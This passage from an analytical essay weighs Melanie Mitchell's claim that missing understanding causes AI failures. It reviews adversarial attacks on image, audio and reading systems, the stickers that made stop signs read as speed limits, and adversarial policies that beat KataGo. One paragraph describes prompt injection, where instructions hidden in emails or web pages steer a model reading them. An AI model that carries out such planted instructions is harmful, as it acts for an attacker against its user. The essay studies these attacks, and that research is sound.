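Moving the paddle up by a few pixels would hardly trouble a human player, and Schema Networks scored about as well with the raised paddle as in the standard game. A3C did far worse with the raised paddle. However, Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the standard game, so readers can't tell how far its performance fell, and the experiment doesn't show that it had been superhuman before the change. A3C's scores also varied widely. With the raised paddle, the picture-only version averaged 0.6 points with a standard deviation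 of 20, so some games must have gone quite well.

The researchers worked for Vicarious, the company that developed Schema Networks, and had an interest in the outcome. But they favored A3C in one respect, by averaging only the best two of its five training attempts. These details can't explain a gap as large as the one in the table. The experiment supports the claim that a program can play a game without having learned how the paddle and ball work, though "completely lost" describes some of the scores better than others.

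### Distracting sentences

Mitchell also classes an experiment by Jia and Liang (2017) under ordinary errors, although the researchers set out to mislead the programs. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* used a test in which a program reads a Wikipedia paragraph and answers a question by picking out words from it. Jia and Liang ended each paragraph with an added sentence that looked relevant but did not change the answer.

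One paragraph in the test says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a leading program correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the program changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

Jia and Liang produced such sentences mostly by computer. Their program replaced key words in the question with opposites or similar words, invented a false answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement. Human workers corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer. For each question, Jia and Liang tried up to five of these sentences on the program under test and kept the one that lowered its score the most. The average score of 16 programs fell from 75% to 36% on a measure that gives partial credit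 for overlapping words. When the researchers also allowed ungrammatical strings of words, the average of four programs dropped to about 7%.

Choosing the most damaging sentence makes this an attack, and exaggerates how often an irrelevant sentence would cause trouble by chance. Jia and Liang also ran a version in which they added one of the approved sentences at random, without testing it on the program first. The 16 scores they list for this version average about 46%, while people's scores on the same task fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%. So the programs were easily distracted even when the sentences weren't chosen to exploit their individual weaknesses, although the sentences still came from people who knew what would confuse such programs.

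Jia and Liang point out that this weakness is the opposite of the one that image attacks exploit. Image attacks make a classifier change its answer when nothing that matters in the picture has changed, whereas the reading programs they tested missed changes that did matter, treating a sentence about the wrong man in the wrong game as if it answered the question. Small changes fool both kinds of program, but fixing one weakness could easily make the other worse, because a program that becomes less sensitive to small changes may also miss a "not".

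Mitchell's example from face recognition also belongs with the attacks. She says that small amounts of noise seriously harmed the best programs, which sounds like the noise from a bad camera, but the study she cites is *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018). A later survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), lists the study with research on attacks.

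### How adversarial examples work

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for deliberately altered pictures that fool neural networks. They took a picture that the network labelled correctly and picked a wrong label for it. A computer then searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that wrong label, keeping every pixel within the normal range from black to white. The search resembles training, but it adjusts the picture instead of the network's weights.

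"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that tiny changes to a picture's pixels could make an image-recognition network mislabel it. The method worked for every network and every picture the researchers tried. They got AlexNet to label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" by changing the pixels by about 0.0065 on average, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. People could hardly see any difference.

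Szegedy and colleagues also compared these changes with random noise, using images of handwritten digits. The network still classified about half of the digits correctly when the noise was so heavy that people could barely read them, but it got none right after deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large. With lighter noise that was still larger than the deliberate changes, two of their networks made no errors.

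Arithmetic can show why a deliberate change does so much more than noise. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Suppose also that it has 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel of a 100-by-100 picture, and that every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. A picture of a dog scores −4.

An attacker who knows the weights adds 0.01 to each input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from each input with a negative weight. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, so all 10,000 together raise it by 10, from −4 to +6, and the classifier outputs "cat". Any change larger than 0.004 per input would have raised the score above zero.

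If chance instead decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.01, each change still moves the score by 0.001, but roughly half push it up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. The typical total of many random steps grows only with the square root of their number. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the noise typically moves the score by 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The dog's score ends up at about −3.9 or −4.1, and the image is still classified as a dog. To move the score by 10, the noise would have to be a hundred times larger, changing each pixel by the full range from black to white.

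Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy generalised this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A classifier's score changes by the size of the alteration, times the average size of the weights, times the number of inputs, so with enough inputs, an alteration too small to see can have a large effect. They used this to build a fast attack that works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel a small step in that direction. Against a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

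The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) still uses the argument to show how a large number of inputs can make linear classifiers vulnerable, but the argument doesn't settle why deep networks are vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that deep networks behave unusually non-linearly in exactly the directions in which attacks change a picture.

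Mitchell claims that programs can fail when a situation differs "even in a small degree" from their training. The evidence for this is overwhelming when an attacker chooses the change, but much weaker when the change happens by chance. Very slight noise did little or nothing to the networks of 2013, and the ordinary inputs that caused trouble in the other experiments (thick fog, a pasted elephant and a game with three balls) differed noticeably from the training data. The op-ed makes chance failures look more alarming by putting them next to attacks.

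Attackers don't always need to know a network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues designed pictures to fool one network, then tested them on others and found error rates between 2% and 87%, depending on the pair. Some of the other networks had trained on entirely different pictures. An attacker could therefore design pictures using their own network and try them on the real target, though these figures suggest that they often won't work.

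### Stickers on a stop sign

A slight change to a digital picture may disappear when someone prints it, and an attacker on the street cannot control the light or the camera angle. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed changes to survive such conditions. Their program searched for a single pattern that worked across many photographs of a sign taken from different distances and angles. It kept the pattern on the sign, shaped it to look like graffiti and steered it towards colours that a printer could reproduce.

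The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions. Their classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photos. They then filmed the sign with a phone on a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour, and got the same label in 84.8% of the frames they tested. A second classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 80" from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames. Both classifiers correctly identified unaltered stop signs almost every time.

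Mitchell writes instead that stickers could make "a self-driving car's vision system mistake it as a yield sign". But the attackers were trying to get the stop sign classified as a speed limit sign, and they succeeded. With another set of stickers, "yield" was the top label in only one of the 15 photographs, at 21% confidence against 20% for "stop". *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which describes an attack that puts the sticker on the camera instead of the sign, also summarizes the earlier result as a stop sign misread as a speed limit sign. Mitchell's mistake understates the danger, since a car that detects a yield sign at least slows down.

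Mitchell's phrase "a self-driving car's vision system" overstates what was tested. Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers themselves from standard designs and had full knowledge of their weights. They also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped the pictures more or less at random, the attack still produced the intended label 70% of the time for one classifier and 60% for the other. But a car has to find the sign in the street before it can classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply from another team, reported that programs which do this resisted the stickers. Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their method did fool such a detector. None of these were tests on a working car, where the software can compare many frames and may also have a map that shows a stop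 sign at the junction.

### Commands hidden in sound

The op-ed's last example is a sound that people hear as background music but that carries a hidden command to "a Siri or Alexa system". The source is *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), in which Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a speech-transcription network. They picked 10 false transcriptions at random for each of 100 recordings. For each transcription, they searched for a faint sound that would make the network produce exactly those words when added to the recording, and they succeeded every time. The added sound was typically 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking in it.

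Adding sound to five seconds of classical music could also make the network transcribe it as a sentence, although the addition had to be somewhat louder. Making the network transcribe speech as silence required the quietest addition of any attack.

This is an impressive result about DeepSpeech, but it falls short of what Mitchell describes. Carlini and Wagner did not attack Siri or Alexa, and they again had full access to the network, which they would not have had with either assistant. They fed the sound files directly into the network. The attack failed when they played the sounds through a loudspeaker, so they wrote that it posed "a limited real-world threat". They expected others to overcome this problem, which soon happened. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) reports that a 2018 method, CommanderSong, worked through the air with music clips, though it added noticeable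 noise. Mitchell's scenario was therefore plausible when she wrote, but the paper she cited did not demonstrate it.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial pictures remain a problem even though researchers have moved on from the networks on which they discovered them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (February 2026) still tries to explain them, after more than a decade of attacks, defences and theories. Convolutional networks, which include AlexNet and ResNet, look for the same small patterns all over a picture.

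Defences have improved. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on attacked digits along with normal ones, and its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. It still assigned high confidence to most of its remaining mistakes. Many defences are still based on this kind of training, but the resulting networks make more errors on attacked pictures than on clean ones.

A score for robustness to attack depends on how large a change the attacker may make and how well the attacker searches for one that works. A network that withstands one method may fail against the next, and Hendrycks and Dietterich observed in 2018 that new defences "quickly succumb to new attacks". A good score is therefore a much weaker guarantee than a low error rate in fog, because attackers can study the network and adapt.

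Attacks on text have changed more. A reading program that was fooled in 2017 could only give a wrong answer, whereas a language model in 2026 may read a user's email or browse the web and then act on what it finds. The developer's rules, the user's request and the web page all reach the model as text, and the model has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. In an attack that researchers call prompt injection, an attacker writes an instruction into a page or an email, perhaps where a person would not see it. If the attack works, the model carries out the instruction as if the user had given it.

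Developers train models to ignore such instructions, screen incoming text for them and limit what a model may do without the user's approval. These measures make the attack harder, but nobody has found one that reliably stops it. The weakness resembles the one Jia and Liang exploited, since the model mistakes text that looks like a user's instruction for a real one. An office worker who read a line on a restaurant's website telling her to forward her company's files would know it had not come from her boss. Unlike Szegedy or Carlini, the attacker does not need the network's weights or any mathematics, only a way to put words where the model will read them, such as a product review or an email.

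## Whether lack of understanding is what causes the failures

Mitchell claims that AI programs lack humanlike understanding, that they fail in strange ways, and that the lack of understanding causes these failures. The third claim could be false even if the first two are true. She stated it without qualification in The New York Times, but a month earlier she had treated it as an open question. Before the 2018 Santa Fe workshop, Mitchell and her co-organizers asked the participants whether a lack of understanding makes deep networks susceptible to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool them. They also asked whether anyone could defend against such attacks without giving the networks humanlike understanding.

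### The danger of a circular explanation

Mitchell's claim that a lack of understanding causes these failures could be circular. If the only reason to think that a network doesn't understand stop signs is that stickers fool it, then its lack of understanding can't explain why stickers fool it. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient that he sleeps badly because he has insomnia has explained nothing, since "insomnia" is a name for sleeping badly.

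Mitchell needs evidence of missing understanding that is separate from the failures themselves. The workshop's list of abilities that accompany understanding could provide it. For example, a researcher could test whether programs recognize a concept in an unfamiliar form, then check whether those that do badly are also easier to attack. A researcher could also examine how a program gets its right answers. If it gets them from the wrong part of the picture, something is missing even while it makes no mistakes, and the researcher can predict where mistakes will occur.

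### Networks that learn shortcuts

The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature* retells an example from Mitchell's book. A graduate student trained a network to sort photographs by whether they contained an animal, and it seemed to work, but he later found that it was sorting by whether the background was blurred. Nature photographers usually focus on the animal, which blurs the background. Mitchell comments that a machine "learns what it observes in the data", even if that is irrelevant to the task.

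This explanation isn't circular, because the student could discover the reliance on blur while the network was still doing well and use it to predict that the network would label a soft-focus portrait of a vase as containing an animal.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many failures of deep learning come from shortcuts like this one, which do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. These tests don't expose the shortcuts because researchers usually split one collection of data at random into training and test sets, so any accidental regularity appears in both. One network was trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, then did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was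 there to make its predictions.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network on a very simple task, telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to different corners. Shape, size and position all predicted the right answer in the training pictures, so the network could not have learned from them which one mattered.

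People would go by shape, because they already know that moving an object doesn't change what it is. This supports Mitchell's view that common sense fills in what examples leave out. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it looks for the same patterns all over a picture. An engineer can therefore block the shortcut by choosing a different design. It would be odd to say that the network then understands stars, though its design arguably contains a little common sense about position.

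A shortcut shows that a learner could solve the task without the ability the examiner had in mind, but it doesn't show that the learner lacks understanding in general. Rats that once seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour were in fact smelling the paint. They took this shortcut even though rats have bodies, explore actively and know a good deal about objects, all of which are on the workshop's list of features. Students who learn a chapter by rote also take a shortcut, and multiple-choice exams often reward them for it.

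Geirhos and colleagues also argue that networks do generalize to new cases, but in ways that people would not. Networks label some abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence, although nothing like them was in the training data, and they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture "elephant".

All this gives Mitchell's causal claim real content. The network that sorted by blur would fail on a sharp snapshot because it had no concept of an animal to apply there. But the explanation works because the student found the blur. If people had known only that the network didn't understand animals, they would not have known which pictures to worry about.

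### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

People can easily see shortcuts like blur once someone points them out. Tiny changes to pixels are harder to explain as shortcuts, because people can't see anything in them. Some researchers thought they were flukes caused by accidents in the training data or by the large number of pixels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that the changes exploit patterns that help to classify pictures but that people can't perceive.

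They define a feature as any measurement a network can take from a picture. Suppose a network must tell cats from dogs, and a cat counts as +1 and a dog as −1. A feature is useful if its value, multiplied by the animal's number, is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change allowed to each picture.

If ear shape averages 0.6 and the attacker can lower this by 0.1, it stays at 0.5, so ear shape is robust. If a faint pattern in the pixels averages 0.4 and the same attacker can lower it by 1, it falls to −0.6. This pattern is useful but not robust, because after the attack it indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training involves no attacker, so it rewards a network for using both features.

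Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether such fragile patterns carry real information.

1. They trained an ordinary network on the collection.
2. For each training photograph they picked a new label at random. A photograph of a dog might get the label "cat".
3. They altered the photograph very slightly, so that the network from step 1 classified it as a cat. People still saw a dog.
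4. They put the altered dog into a new training set under the label "cat", and did the same with all the other photographs. To a person, the labels in this set look simply wrong.
5. They trained a new network on this set alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should have got about 10% right, the rate for guessing among ten classes. It got 63.3% right, while a network trained on the original photographs got 95.3%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%.

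A little visible information could have slipped through along with the alterations, so Ilyas and colleagues ran a stricter version in which the new label depended on the old one. For example, they relabelled every dog as a "cat". A network that learned from visible shapes would then have called ordinary dogs cats and got nearly everything wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet. It must have learned what cats look like from the faint patterns, even though the training images labelled "cat" visibly showed dogs.

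The same idea explains why a picture designed to fool one network often fools others. Networks that train on similar photographs pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set that looks mislabelled. The first network's adversarial pictures most often fooled the designs that learned most from that set.

On this account, a network that labels an altered picture of a dog as a cat is working as trained, using evidence that helped it classify pictures correctly in training. Its answer is a mistake only because people consider that evidence irrelevant. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". If they are right, "lack of understanding" is a misleading name for the cause, because the network has found useful evidence in the pictures that people miss.

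Mitchell has a fairly good reply. The experiment tested the new network on photographs from the same collection, and networks that rely on shortcuts do well on that kind of test. So the faint patterns may come from how people took and stored the photographs, much like the blurred backgrounds. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these patterns to classify things if they could recognize them. They might use them as clues, but someone who learned that most cat photographs contain a certain faint pattern would not conclude that a dog with the pattern added is a cat. People distinguish the signs of a cat from what makes something a cat, but training a network only to predict labels does not require it to learn that distinction.

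Researchers still disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are tied to things people recognize, perhaps small parts of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. That would make the network's evidence more like ours than it seems. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as ordinary features of an image. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that exploit such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in the weights of one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such bugs in a footnote. Another network with the same training might not have the same blind spot, so it looks more like an accidental flaw in one network than a missing concept.

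### Whether people are fooled too

If people, who understand what they see, could be fooled in the same way, understanding would not protect against such attacks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered pictures to fool ten networks at once, networks whose input was blurred roughly as the eye blurs it. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, and people then had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

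In some trials neither label was correct, and people shown, for example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" chose "dog" more often than chance would predict. In other trials one label was correct, and the alterations made people choose the wrong one more often. Of 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 did worse on the altered pictures than on the clean ones. To check that the added noise wasn't simply making the animals harder to see, the researchers also tested pictures to which they had added the same alteration upside down. The difference was weaker in this comparison, as 22 of the 35 did worse when the alteration was the right way up.

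These attacks made much larger changes than those that fool networks, altering pixels by up to about a sixth of the range from black to white. People could notice the changes and generally weren't fooled if they had time to look. A follow-up, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), removed the time limit and used smaller changes, some of only 2 steps on a scale of 255. People saw two versions of a picture and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the picture showed something else. They leaned towards the version that the networks rated as more catlike, by 3 to 7 percentage points depending on the experiment.

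So people seem to be slightly sensitive to the patterns that networks rely on, but that is far from being fooled. Someone who finds one picture of a bus very slightly more catlike than another still knows that both show a bus. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) maintains that nobody knows of a true adversarial example for human vision, and that optical illusions and ambiguous pictures do not count.

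*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) tested whether people could guess a machine's wrong answers. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects. Given the machine's label and a random one, people picked the machine's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. They also did better than chance on pictures that looked like television static. When people chose from 48 labels, about 90% of them agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

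The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the test used 48 pictures and 48 labels, and anyone who matched the machine on just two pictures counted as agreeing with it. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data and found that people had matched the machine on only about 10% of the pictures, against 2% by chance. None of the 335 participants matched it on even half. The researchers then repeated the test on ten of the pictures with four labels each. When the alternatives to the machine's label were random, people agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time. When all four labels suited the picture's obvious features, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the machine confidently labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", but people could not tell whether to choose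 "volcano", "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp".

Machines and people therefore use some of the same features but draw very different conclusions from them. Zhou and Firestone suggest one reason is that the networks had to pick a label from a list, with no way to indicate that a picture merely resembled a bagel. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. So some of the odd answers may come from how researchers set the task.

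They also suggest that people don't notice the faintest attacks because human eyes aren't sharp enough. If so, part of people's immunity comes from poor eyesight, not understanding. Elsayed and colleagues leave two other possibilities open. People with time to look may resist attacks because their brains send signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, which would fit Mitchell's view that knowledge guides perception. Or people may be just as vulnerable as networks, but to attacks that nobody has been able to design, since an attacker can search through a network's weights but not a brain's. The comparison shows a large difference between people and networks, but it doesn't show that understanding causes it.

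### Robustness without understanding

A more direct test of the causal claim is to make a network more robust and see whether that required anything like understanding. Training a network on pictures altered to fool it, the defence that Goodfellow and colleagues tried, does make it more robust.

Ilyas and colleagues' account explains why training on attacked pictures helps. Ordinary training reduces a network's average error on unaltered pictures, while training on attacked pictures reduces its error after the worst small change to each one. In the example of cats and dogs, the faint pattern helps on clean pictures, with an average of 0.4, but does harm after the attack, at −0.6, so the network learns to rely on it less. The network then becomes less accurate on clean pictures, because it gives up evidence that was useful there.

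Ilyas and colleagues produced some robustness even without attacks in the final training. They used a network trained against attacks to rebuild each photograph so that it kept mainly the features that network relied on. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt photographs was accurate on normal pictures and considerably harder to fool.

A defender of Mitchell could answer that such networks have moved towards human understanding, since they now rely more on what people can see. This answer has some merit, and Ilyas and colleagues say that robust networks will need human assumptions built into their training. But the assumption here is only that very small changes to pixels don't matter, which an engineer can state without knowing what a cat is. The method can therefore reduce the failures without supplying causal models, analogy or common sense. How far it can reduce them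 is unclear, because the defended networks still make many errors under attack, and a network trained against one sort of change may be vulnerable to another.

### The Go program that lost to a weak player

Great skill doesn't guarantee robustness either. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely.

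Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It could try out positions on KataGo's network but not see the weights. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of games against a version of KataGo that already played much better than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

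The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

The attack on KataGo is better evidence for Mitchell than most of the experiments she cites. The attacker changed no pixels and made only legal moves, so poor human eyesight can't explain why people and KataGo respond differently. KataGo misjudges whether a ring of stones is alive, a concept that is easy to state and that amateurs learn without difficulty.

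The attempts to fix this weakness matter more for the causal claim. KataGo's developer had it play a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings, and the original attacker soon won almost no games. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to counter it. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence, then beat this version in 81% of games. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a quite different design, but rings defeated that too.

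To human players, the new rings hardly differed from the old ones and were no harder to deal with. The program had seen a great many examples in which rings decided the game, but it still had not learned a concept of a ring that covered the next variation. This kind of abstraction is on the workshop's list, and here a researcher can test for it separately by showing the program a ring of an unfamiliar size or position and checking whether it judges the ring correctly. If it doesn't, the researcher can predict that an attacker will find a way to win.

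Even so, it would be strange to say that KataGo doesn't understand Go, when professionals study its moves to improve their own. It lacks one concept but has many others that no human has. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it lacks this concept because it trained against copies of itself. An opponent that misjudges rings in the same way will never exploit the mistake, so neither learns to correct it. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the attackers trained against a fixed version of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats, while a human player who lost the same way twice would start to watch for rings. Wang and colleagues found that beating the defended program took more computing power than beating the original, so a lot more training of the same kind might eventually make the attack impractical.

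### How much of the causal claim survives

One way to test whether a lack of understanding causes the failures is to supply the understanding and see whether they stop. The Breakout experiment came close to doing this. Kansky and colleagues' program, which had learned rules of cause and effect, coped with the raised paddle far better than an ordinary game-learning network. This suggests that the network scored low partly because it lacked causal knowledge, but the support is modest because the two programs also differed in other ways.

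Mitchell's claim therefore holds best if lack of understanding is treated as a partial cause of failures in which a program has learned a stand-in for a concept and is then given a case where the stand-in does not match the concept. The blurred backgrounds and the Go rings are both examples, and in each, researchers can identify what is missing without waiting for the program to fail.

When tiny changes to pixels fool a network, blaming its lack of understanding comes close to just renaming the failure. The number of pixels, the network's reliance on fragile patterns, and a training method that rewards any pattern that works explain much of the failure. They also suggest what an engineer might change. The network may not understand cats, but knowing this doesn't help predict how large an alteration it can withstand or which defence will work.

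Mitchell's diagnosis predicts that engineers who fix one weakness will keep finding others, as happened in Go. But the rival account predicts much the same, since a network that stops using one fragile pattern may have many others. Researchers could tell the two accounts apart if someone built a system that withstood every attack they could devise but still failed separate tests of abstraction and causal reasoning. Nobody has built such a system, so her more cautious wording of 2020, that a lack of understanding "may underlie" these limits, fits the evidence better than the op-ed does.

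## Whether larger networks and more data are enough

If missing concepts cause some of these failures, a larger network trained on more data might acquire those concepts and stop failing. Mitchell thought this unlikely. In the abstract for the 2019 reprint of her New York Times op-ed, she wrote that "deeper networks and larger datasets alone are not likely to unlock" the barrier of meaning. Mark Zuckerberg and Shane Legg had predicted that AI would pass human level by about the mid-2020s, and Mitchell wrote that she was "certain these latest forecasts will fall short as well."

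Either claim could be true without the other. Scale alone might not be enough while some other method reaches human level on Legg's schedule, or scale might be enough but take until 2040. It makes sense that she was surer of the forecast, because it covered only about eight years and her claim about scale has no time limit.

### Why she expected the forecasts to fail

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blames overconfident forecasts on four fallacies. The one most relevant to scale is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any impressive program brings general AI nearer. IBM described Watson, its question-answering system, as "a first step into cognitive systems", and GPT-3 earned similar praise as a step toward general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this reasoning the first-step fallacy. His brother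 Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus and Mitchell both see common sense as the obstacle to progress along this supposed continuum.

The comparison is persuasive because everyone knows that climbing trees doesn't lead to the moon, but nobody knows with similar certainty what leads to intelligence. Dreyfus's point therefore counts against anyone who claims to know that a program is a first step, but it can't show that the program isn't one. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, fits the warning well, since it could do nothing but play chess. GPT-3 is a poor fit because its successors hold conversations, translate and write software, abilities their developers achieved partly by enlarging the same kind of network.

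Mitchell also warns against judging how hard a task is for machines by how hard people find it. Machines have mastered chess and complex mathematics, while things that people do without much thought are the hardest. Her examples in 2021 were making sense of what we see, carrying on a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone. Conversation no longer belongs on that list, so how hard a task is for machines depends a good deal on the methods available at the time.

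Third, Mitchell criticizes the habit of naming programs after the abilities their makers hope they will have. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested that a programmer who had called part of a program UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believed that it understood anything. Mitchell makes the same complaint about the names of tests. After programs outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a headline announced that a machine had beaten humans at understanding language, although the test covered only a small part of general language understanding.

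The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that networks with billions of connections were a few orders of magnitude short of the brain's trillions, and that "the hardware people will fix that". Mitchell cites evidence from psychology and neuroscience that human thinking depends on the body and the emotions. If machines need these too, adding connections won't be enough. But the evidence concerns how people think, and a machine might develop similar abilities in a different way.

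Mitchell is more cautious about scale here than in the op-ed. She calls it a matter of debate whether more layers and more training data can produce understanding or whether something more fundamental is missing. She also expected the field to keep cycling between "springs" of enthusiasm and "winters" of collapse, though no winter had come by late 2026.

### Letter strings in an altered alphabet

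Mitchell has also tested these systems herself. One series of experiments uses letter-string puzzles, which Hofstadter proposed as a simple way to study analogy. The solver sees *abcd* change to *abce* and has to change *ijkl* in the same way. Most people answer *ijkm*.

The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle, and the psychologists concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reproducing its training data, which must contain the alphabet in its usual order many times.

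Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this objection on 263 people and three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They made 28 new alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and made others from symbols. One alphabet swapped *b* and *u*, so it began *a u c d e*. Each puzzle included the alphabet to use.

Suppose that *aucd* changes to *auce*, and the solver has to change *qrst* in the same way. In this alphabet *a*, *u*, *c* and *d* are consecutive, and the change replaces the last letter, *d*, with the next one, *e*. The letter after *t* is now *b*, so the answer is *qrsb*. A solver who reverts to the ordinary alphabet will answer *qrsu*.

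Lewis and Mitchell's printed example has *ijkl* in place of *qrst*. Its answer is *ijkm* in either alphabet, so a model could ignore the new order and still answer correctly. Any puzzles like this would hide some of the models' reliance on the familiar alphabet.

On the simplest puzzles, people did well with every alphabet, while all three models did much worse with the altered ones. The models could mostly follow the new order, since they usually answered correctly when Lewis and Mitchell asked which letter came before or after another. The contrast was weaker on harder puzzles, such as those that also required going from letters to numbers or reversing a string, where people and models both did badly even with the normal alphabet.

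The other experiments in the study gave mixed results. In puzzles with a grid of digits and one blank, moving the blank away from its usual corner worsened the models' performance but not people's. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. In a story-matching task, the order of the possible answers affected the models' choices but not people's.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) disputed Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, presenting evidence that language models can solve puzzles with altered alphabets too. Lewis and Mitchell's test was also rather severe. They were examining claims about models that answer straight away, so they didn't ask the models to work through the steps first, and they left out models specially trained in reasoning. The human participants had one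 or two minutes for each puzzle. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar material when it answered at once, but it is weak evidence about the reasoning models that followed.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Mitchell's group tested those later models on puzzles made of coloured grids. The AI researcher François Chollet had published a set of such puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count.

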